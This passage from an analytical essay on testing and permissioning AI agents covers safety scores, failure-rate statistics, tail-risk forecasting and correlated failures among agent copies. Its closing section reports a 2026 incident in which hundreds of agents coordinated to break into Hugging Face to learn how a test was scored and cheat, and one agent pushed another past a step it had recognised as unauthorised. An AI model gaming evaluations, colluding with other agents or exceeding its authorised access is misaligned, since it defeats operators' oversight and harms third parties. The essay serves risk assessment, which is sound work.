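Unfortunately, the safety score has the same weakness that led them to keep it separate. It follows the classical definition of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity:

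Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

The three refund agents described earlier each handle 10,000 refunds a month. A makes 100 errors of $20, B makes 99 of $1 and one of $500,000, and C makes 1,000 of $2. In this example, every error breaks the rule about correct amounts, and the judge rates the $500,000 error high and all the others low.

| Agent | Compliance | Harm severity | Safety | Monthly loss |
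|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.9975 | $2,000 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.7425 | 0.9974 | $500,099 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.975 | $2,000 |

A and B look almost the same, and C looks the least safe, even though only B's $1 errors are smaller than C's. If all 100 of B's errors cost $500,000 each, B would lose $50 million a month, but its safety score would be 0.99, still better than C's.

Averaging is only part of the cause. The severity scale also stops at 1, so the worst possible violation counts just four times as much as a trivial one. Weighting violations in dollars would easily separate A from B once the $500,000 error had occurred in testing.

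The published results may show something similar. GPT-5.2's safety score on τ-bench is 0.968, but its harm severity score is 0.375, so its violations had an average weight of 0.625 (1 − 0.375). A medium violation weighs 0.5, so at least one must have been high-severity. Anyone setting permissions would learn more from that violation than from the safety score. Rabanser and colleagues also publish a chart that counts violations by severity, which is more useful here than the single score.

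### What the tests leave out

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, the newest being Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. These figures don't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so they can't show whether discrimination is still as poor in the best current agents.

The tests cover two benchmarks, and neither resembles the work that PocketOS's agent was doing. Rabanser and colleagues also used one scaffold per benchmark (the software that runs the agent's loop and offers it tools). The same model could have a different profile with another scaffold, such as one that requires confirmation before each change. A company should therefore use a published profile to decide what to test, then repeat the tests on the agent it will use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot, but meeting them means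 little unless the scores were measured with the same tools and on similar tasks.

GPT-4o's severity ratings are another weak point. It was instructed to rate exposed personal data, security problems and corrupted records between 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, a range the formula treats as medium. Under a different conversion, the same violations could have counted twice as much. The instructions also define an unauthorised change as one the customer neither requested nor confirmed. An agent that processed Mei Davis's return before she confirmed it would probably pass, because she had requested it.

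Because the tests include no attackers, a high robustness score shows only that the agent copes with typos and broken tools. With 78 runs per model on τ-bench, the tests also can't rule out severe failures that happen once in a few hundred tasks.

### Systematic and erratic failures

An agent's failures are systematic if it makes the same mistake each time it is given the same task, such as a refund agent that always refunds delivery charges against the shop's policy. They are erratic if its behaviour varies from run to run, such as a refund agent that occasionally picks the wrong order.

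Outcome consistency only partly separates the two, because it is based on whether the agent succeeded or failed, not on what it did. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 20.5% of its τ-bench runs and scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, so it must have failed most of those tasks every time. It might have made the same mistake on each attempt or a different one.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question with a standard decomposition from statistics:

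Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that keeps switching between options has a lot of variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for purely systematic errors to 1 for purely erratic ones.

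If an agent passes a pass-or-fail test with probability *p*, its average squared error is 1 − *p*. The bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence equals *p*. An agent that fails a test one time in five therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.8 on that test. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the probability that a randomly chosen failure would become a success if the agent repeated the test.

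Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. To check whether this was because harder questions take longer, they divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were clearly more erratic, although accuracy was similar. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors, since a model that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish.

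Larger models made fewer errors, both systematic and erratic. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more systematic. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as erratic or became more so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics have objected to that conclusion more than to the measurements. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence is only a proportion, so a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance counts as highly "incoherent", while a rock, which never varies, counts as perfectly coherent. The objection is right, and it matters for permissions. If one agent fails 1,000 times and 90% of its failures are erratic, while another fails 50 times and always systematically, the first has more systematic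 failures (100 against 50) despite its higher error-incoherence. A company therefore needs the number of each kind of failure as well as the proportion. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that erratic errors have at least three different causes, which need different fixes. Tech Policy Press' *the blind spot in ai safety* accepts the observations but denies that they support the conclusion for governance. A company can set a refund agent's permissions without settling that dispute, because the right permissions depend on that agent's own failures.

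Systematic failures are easier to restrict. Once the shop finds one through testing, it can block that action or send that kind of request to staff, and the agent can keep the rest of its access. But if the shop misses it, the agent will repeat the error with every customer who makes the same request, and an outsider who discovers it can trigger it at will. Repeating the task doesn't help, since the agent will give the same wrong answer.

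Repetition helps with erratic failures. Suppose an agent calculates the wrong refund 20% of the time, independently on each attempt. If it calculates every refund three times and the shop pays only an amount that at least two attempts agree on, no more than 10.4% of refunds will be wrong. If the agent instead always gets the same 20% of requests wrong in the same way, 20% of refunds will still be wrong.

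Hägele and colleagues warn that combining attempts in this way may be impractical when actions are irreversible. A refund is manageable because the agent can calculate the amount several times before any money moves. A coding agent that changes files at every step can't make repeated attempts like this unless each one has its own copy of the files. Erratic failures are also hard to block in advance, because nobody can list the actions involved. An agent that fails this way can work fairly freely on drafts and reversible changes, but its irreversible actions need limits that apply whatever the mistake is, such as size caps, rate caps and delays.

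## How much testing shows that a severe failure is rare

A company could relax some of these limits if it knew that severe failures almost never happened. The obvious way to find out is to run the agent many times and count the severe failures. The rarer they have to be, the more runs this takes.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of failing severely on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so seeing one is evidence that *p* is small. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies:

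(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no severe failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. A bound of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean trials, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. If one severe failure occurs, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

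Refund agent B sends $500,000 to the wrong account once in 10,000 refunds. The shop would need 30,000 clean refunds, or three months of work, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below that. At the same confidence level, even a model with no severe failures in Princeton's 78 τ-bench runs could have a true rate of nearly 4%. GPT-6 Astra had a 0% failure rate in OpenAI's test of staying within an authorised target. Its true rate could still be as high as 3% if the test had 100 trials, or 0.03% if it had 10,000.

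The true rate may be far below this upper bound. But the bound can be too low if the trials are not independent, as when copies of one agent share a weakness, or if the grader misses failures. If the grader misses one severe failure in five, the bound becomes 3.75/*n*. The trials must also resemble the agent's real work, and testing must start again for each new version of the model unless someone can show that the old results still apply.

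### The probabilities that safety standards allow

Other industries have set limits on how often severe failures may occur. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for large aircraft, allows a lower probability for each step up in severity. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three to the upper limit of each probability range.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
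|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 (four months) |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | 3 billion (342,000 years) |

The strictest figure comes from dividing the accident target for a whole aircraft among its possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is less than one accident in 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000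 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

Factories and chemical plants use IEC 61508, an international standard with four "safety integrity levels" for protective systems such as emergency shutdowns. Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk they face with the risk they are willing to accept (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). According to Engineers Ireland's *safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis*, a system that acts only when something goes wrong may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed at level 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at level 4. For systems that work continuously, the range runs from 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at the lenient end of level 1 to 10⁻⁹ at the strict end of level 4.

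An agent that handles separate requests is closer to the first kind of system, and by the rule of three, testing could feasibly show that it meets even level 4. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000. The hourly figures, however, are impractical to confirm by testing.

### Why testing cannot establish the strictest figures

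In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Running one unit until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 units at once would take 114 years. They add that cost rarely allows testing more than ten units at once.

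Testing still takes too long even if engineers fix bugs as they find them. They can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove each bug, then extend the line to predict when the program will be good enough. For one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the line reaches the target after 23 bugs are removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent bugs show up early, so the ones that remain are rare and fixing each one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

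Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what someone with no prior opinion about a system should conclude from a clean record. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the system has an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. If the same formula holds for refunds, an agent that has handled 1,000 without a severe error has only a 9% chance of handling the next 10,000 without one. Few people start with no opinion, but to justify a much better forecast, they need evidence from outside the test.

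The developer's record can also serve as evidence. If a method has met the required standard in all *n* of its past projects, the same kind of calculation puts the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh project falls short. That figure assumes the eleventh project is like the others, and a new AI model may not be much like the last one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good record combined with a long test without failures is modestly better evidence than either alone.

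Aircraft nevertheless use complex software every day. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely instead on "development assurance", which means specifying everything the system must do and verifying that the design does it. This is hard to apply to a language model, because its developer trains it on examples and does not specify each behaviour. Some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable, but their makers could confirm it only after years of use.

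Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process them much faster in testing than in use. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years become 16 months. Many agents fit this exception, unlike flight computers. If a simulated refund takes a minute and the shop runs 1,000 simulations at once, it can finish three million trials in about 50 hours. At ten cents each (an invented price), the trials would cost $300,000.

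The harder part is writing three million refund requests that resemble what customers will ask for. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable in one setting than in another, and in 1993 nobody could use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another. Simulation therefore makes it practical to establish a bound of one in a million for narrow, repetitive work, but that bound holds only in the simulator.

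### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get more out of each run by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for it. This is importance sampling, an old technique in statistics. The tester alters the model so that it fails more often, collects *k* outputs from the altered version and weights each one:

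Estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × sum over outputs of [*P*(*x*) / *A*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model produces output *x*, *A*(*x*) is the probability that the altered model does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if *x* is harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose a refund agent enters the wrong account in 1 of 10,000 refunds, and the altered version does so in 1 of 5. Each wrong refund has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 runs, the altered agent makes about 100 wrong refunds, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original agent's true rate. A tester who ran the original agent 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no wrong refunds. The tester doesn't have to know the failure rate in advance, because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, and software can calculate each output's weight from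 the two versions' probabilities.

The method can underestimate the failure rate without any warning. Suppose half of the original agent's errors come from mistyped digits and half from outdated customer records, and the alteration makes only mistyping more common. The altered agent mistypes in 1 of 5 refunds but uses an outdated record in only 1 of 100,000. Five hundred runs will almost certainly include no errors from outdated records, so the estimate will be half the true rate.

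Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked each request 10,000 times. The researchers also altered each model by calculating how its internal activity differed between safe and unsafe examples, and adding that difference while the model was writing. They kept the altered model as close to the original as they could, for example by switching back to the original after the first few words.

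Angell and colleagues' estimates generally matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 trials of the original model without a failure would only show that the rate is below 0.6%. The comparison with direct sampling is weakest for the rarest failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples used for comparison would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the direct samples contained no failures.

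An agent is harder to test this way. The tester needs the model's internal weights, which usually only its developer has. The experiments also covered only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer exchanges, which multiplies the ratios from every turn, but they have not tested it. This multiplication is likely to make long runs hard to test, because the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to the average squared weight. If the mismatch between the two models raises that average by 10% per turn, it rises 1.6-fold over five turns and about 13,800-fold over 100. A tester could avoid most of this growth by altering the agent only at the step that matters, such as choosing the account, and using the original for the rest.

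The results are also very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one version of a task may therefore be badly wrong when another customer words the same task differently, so a tester has to sample many requests as well as many answers.

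### Extending the tail to more requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from that variation between requests. Each request has its own probability of producing a bad output, and most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. A deployment larger than the test will include requests with higher probabilities than any tested. The paper's method measures how quickly the highest probability rises as the test gets bigger and assumes that the rise continues.

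They found that as the number of requests rises, the logarithm of the highest failure probability among them tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose the worst request in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be 2.67 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. That last request would fail about once in 60 attempts, although no request in the test of 1,000 failed more than once in 10,000.

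The method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, on a scale that makes their pattern linear. Jones and colleagues tried it on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was about 50-fold, so the misses were often large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is dangerous for a company setting permissions because it makes a severe failure look rarer than it is.

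A second experiment is closer to what agents do. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test had made the bad option more likely than not, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that choosing an option in a quiz is still very different from carrying it out with tools.

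For a long task, the main obstacle is measuring the probabilities. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular sentence directly from the model. A tester can't do this for "the agent eventually deletes the wrong database", because that could happen in countless ways, so the tester has to run each task repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 500 times each takes half a million runs, and a task with a failure rate well below 1 in 500 will usually show no failures, even though the method needs those small probabilities. Importance sampling could estimate them, if someone can make it work for long runs.

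The forecast also assumes that the test and the deployment draw on the same mix of requests. If a rare kind of request is missing from the test, the line describes only the common kinds, and the forecast will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show how important this assumption is in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

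### Training a model so that its tail is easier to forecast

No forecasting method can extract information that the test doesn't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small group representing the test and a large one representing deployment. They use the small group to forecast the worst cases in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

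A model could make its forecasts more accurate by failing more often in the test, so the training allows only adjustments that would lower a task's risk. Without this safeguard and with a fixed split, the forecast error fell by nearly 90%, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

In the first experiment, a small language model plays a game in which it must not reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts are strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, which makes the typical error nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecasts each reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

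In the second experiment, an agent takes many steps to reach a goal in a toy grid world where about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The new training method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as training the agent to score better did. When a statistical correction was added to both, the new method reduced the error 52-fold and the ordinary training 26-fold. The new method also cut the worst loss on new layouts by more than two-thirds. A version that estimated each layout's risk from a few sample runs, instead of calculating it exactly, also improved the forecasts.

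The largest model in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error only about threefold and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 groups of messages. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that a model trained to lower its risk score may learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The password score covers only the first word of a reply, so they checked whether the model had learned to leak the password later. It hadn't, but a company that relied on this kind of training would need a similar check that was not used in the training.

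Training also helped when the test contained only mild prompts and the deployment contained stronger ones, but the training had included samples of those stronger prompts. Even a tiny change can cause severe errors if nobody has sampled it. For example, a shop that handles 10,000 refund requests a month might start selling gift cards. If one request in 10,000 involves a gift card, and the agent always sends those refunds to the wrong account, it will make one severe error a month, no matter how many trials it passed before the change. The other 9,999 requests are the same as before.

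### Limiting severity when the probability is unknown

Permissions can compensate for what testing can't show. If no single failure can cost more than *L*, and *n* clean trials put the failure rate below 3/*n*, then the expected loss per action from these failures is below:

3*L*/*n*

Suppose the shop will accept an expected loss of up to $1 per refund from severe errors it has never seen. With a $500 cap, it needs 1,500 trials without a severe error. If a single error could cost $500,000, it needs 1.5 million. Lowering the cap by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces the cost of testing as much as making each trial 1,000 times cheaper.

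The cap also holds when conditions change. Even an agent that mishandles every gift card can lose at most $500 on each one. The shop has to trust the payment software that enforces the cap, but that software only has to compare two numbers.

Aviation regulators reason similarly. Besides setting probability limits, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions. A manufacturer usually can't satisfy this rule by arguing that the failure is very unlikely. PocketOS's system would not have met the rule, because a single command could delete its database.

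Some actions have no obvious cap on the harm they can do. If an agent emails a file of medical records to the wrong person, it exposes every patient in the file. The company can often limit the harm at an earlier step. An agent that can open only the current patient's record can't expose everyone else's. If the job requires the whole file, the company can withhold permission to send it, or add a second barrier so that two things have to go wrong before the records are exposed.

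A second barrier makes harm less likely but no less severe, and a human barrier may help less than expected. The UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, and 1 time in 100 at best. If an agent had completed 30,000 trials without a severe failure and the person checking it achieved the best rate, the upper bound on the chance of both failing would be one in a million, provided that the person was no more likely to miss the agent's rare errors than any others.

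Surgery is a harder case, because a wrong cut can kill the patient and no limit on a robot's permissions can make that less severe. A strict rule against uncapped actions would ban surgical robots. But Littlewood and Strigini observe that human surgeons fail fairly often too, so a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk to patients. The robot then has to do at least as well as the surgeon, whose failure rate may be high enough to test against. If surgeons made a fatal error in 1 of 1,000 operations (an invented figure), 3,000 realistic trials without one would be good evidence that the robot was no worse. An uncapped permission is therefore justifiable if someone has to do the job anyway and testing can show that the agent is at least as safe as the person who does it now. Permission to email the whole file of medical records would rarely meet these conditions, because hardly any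 job requires it.

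## Failures shared by many copies of an agent

A company that is happy with an agent's test results will usually run many copies of it, since an extra copy costs little. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so the company also needs to know how many copies could fail at once.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of wrongly deleting a customer's records. The copies might fail independently, or an event with a 0.1% chance of happening each month might trigger a flaw they all share, making them all fail at once.

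| In any month | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of deletions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no deletions | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 copies fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Both columns have the same average, but the company with the shared flaw will go an average of 83 years without a deletion and then lose 1,000 customers' records at once. Even if only a tenth of each copy's risk comes from the shared flaw, the chance of ten or more deletions in a month is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 900 times the chance if failures were independent.

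Shared failures also make a record without failures weaker evidence of safety. If all 1,000 copies can only fail together, a month without a deletion counts as one trial, which rules out only monthly failure rates above 95%. If the copies failed independently, the same month would count as 1,000 trials, and the rule of three would put the rate below 0.3%.

### Common cause, cascade and coordination

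Copies can fail together in three ways. The first is through a *common cause*, a flaw in the agent itself or in a tool or instruction that all the copies use. The refund agent that mishandles every gift card has such a flaw, and all its copies would make the same error even if they never exchanged information. Copying an agent therefore turns any systematic failure it has into a common cause.

In a *cascade*, one failure triggers others. For example, one copy enters a wrong price in the shop's catalogue, and the other copies follow their instructions correctly and refund the wrong amount.

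In *coordination*, agents influence what other agents choose to do. One copy might leave a note that the identity check is a waste of time, and the copies that read it might start skipping the check.

Isolating the copies from each other would stop the bad catalogue price from spreading and the note from reaching anyone, but it would not help with the gift cards. To tell a cascade from coordination, an investigator can ask whether the later agents were still trying to do their own jobs. Real incidents often mix all three kinds of failure.

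### Evidence that separately built systems fail together

Most research on correlated errors measures common causes, because the researchers test each program or model separately. The classic experiment concerned N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority result. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran one million tests on them. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

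Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. But the finding has held up. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), studies of the method repeatedly found correlated failures.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when failure rates are very low. Independence would solve the testing problem, because two programs that each fail once in 100,000 uses would then fail together once in 10 billion. But to check the assumption, someone would have to count joint failures, which are as rare as the event the company wants to rule out.

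Language models have more in common than those 27 programs did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the models' errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

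Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or were both more accurate than average. In the 71-model dataset, a shared developer added only 2 percentage points to the agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than an average pair. In the 349-model dataset, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and the same increase in accuracy 5. A company that buys its agent and its checker from two leading developers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

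Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Errors in the answer key can also contribute. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong, which would make better models look more correlated than they are. But plausible wrong answers still matter in practice, because real requests have them too.

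*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used forecasts instead of multiple-choice questions. It asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The measure exaggerates shared flaws, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. All three models are also old now.

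In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's attempts at that question and a part that varies between attempts. The shared part made up about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the copies had erred independently and without bias on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

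A standard formula from survey statistics shows why. If every pair among *n* estimates has an error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 30 copies with a correlation of 0.906, the effective number is 1.1. For Spiro's three forecasters it is about 1.2.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the shared error was unchanged. A company that sees 30 copies agree after a discussion therefore learns very little about whether they are right.

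### What correlation does to a vote

Suppose eleven agents vote on whether a refund is correct, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, six or more will be wrong in about 6 of every million cases. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use a simple model of dependence. In a share *ρ* of cases, all the voters are right or wrong together, and in the rest they err independently. If *e* is the error rate of one voter:

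Majority error = (1 − *ρ*) × independent majority error + *ρ* × *e*

If 1% of cases are fully shared, the majority error is 0.99 × 0.0000058 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 5 in 10,000. That is nearly 90 times the independent figure. Almost all of the error comes from the shared cases, so adding more voters would barely reduce it.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes making agents reliable by voting, with a target of 3.4 errors per million actions. It gives the same formula as an upper bound and concludes that eleven voters with a 5% error rate can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. The bound contradicts this, because at 0.99 it is 4.95%, almost the same as a single voter's error rate. The mistake seems to be in the algebra, because the paper's formula for the tolerable correlation gives 1 − *ρ*, the share of cases that must be independent, instead of *ρ*.

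Even with uncorrelated errors, eleven such voters would make 5.8 errors per million, which misses the target of 3.4. Thirteen independent voters would meet it, with about 1 error per million, but the bound then allows only about one fully shared case in 20,000.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between different families of models. At that level, the bound for eleven voters is about 0.4%, or roughly 1,200 times the target. The true error could be lower, because a correlation of 0.08 might come from only a few voters sometimes failing together. But 0.08 looks optimistic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the same kind of correlation between models from different families and found 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on another. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share.

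Even accurate pairwise correlations can fail to show how often all the checkers miss the same error. Suppose three checkers review the same 100 bad refunds and each misses 50. In one shop, all three miss the same 25, and each checker alone misses another 25. In a second shop, no refund is missed by all three, but each pair misses 25 that the third checker catches, and all three catch the remaining 25. In each shop, any two checkers have 25 misses in common, which is exactly what chance would produce, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But if a refund is paid only when all three checkers miss it, the first shop pays 25 bad refunds and the second pays none.

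Chen found that real AI models all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs predict. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model that included every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the 95% interval for the true rate starts at 3.0%, which is still above the prediction. A company that relies on several checkers should therefore count how often they all miss the same error.

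Voting can still help if the company sets the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept claims, calculations and code. Asking one model three times and taking the majority barely improved the results. Choosing the threshold by the harm from each kind of mistake reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority, and also allowing for correlated errors brought the reduction to 16%. For a large refund, where a wrong payment costs more than a delay, the company would require more than a simple majority to approve. But correlated errors make even a unanimous vote less reliable. If three checkers each wrongly approve 5% of bad refunds, all three approve 1 in 8,000 when their errors are independent,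 and about 1 in 1,600 when they all succeed or fail together in 1% of cases.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The measurements so far provide little evidence about agents that influence each other. The best evidence comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in attacking Hugging Face. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

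The agents coordinated by dividing up the work, giving each other assignments and sometimes risking failure on their own tasks to get information for the group. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then set it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, and the first agent carried on.

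A common cause made the coordination much easier. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had also received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The failure was also partly a cascade, because one agent's success gave others access they would not have had. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours.

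But neither a shared flaw nor a cascade would explain what happened on its own. Copies that only shared a flaw would each have tried to cheat separately, and METR thinks that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the group's results alone. In a pure cascade, the later agents would have continued with their own tasks, but many of these agents changed what they were trying to do.

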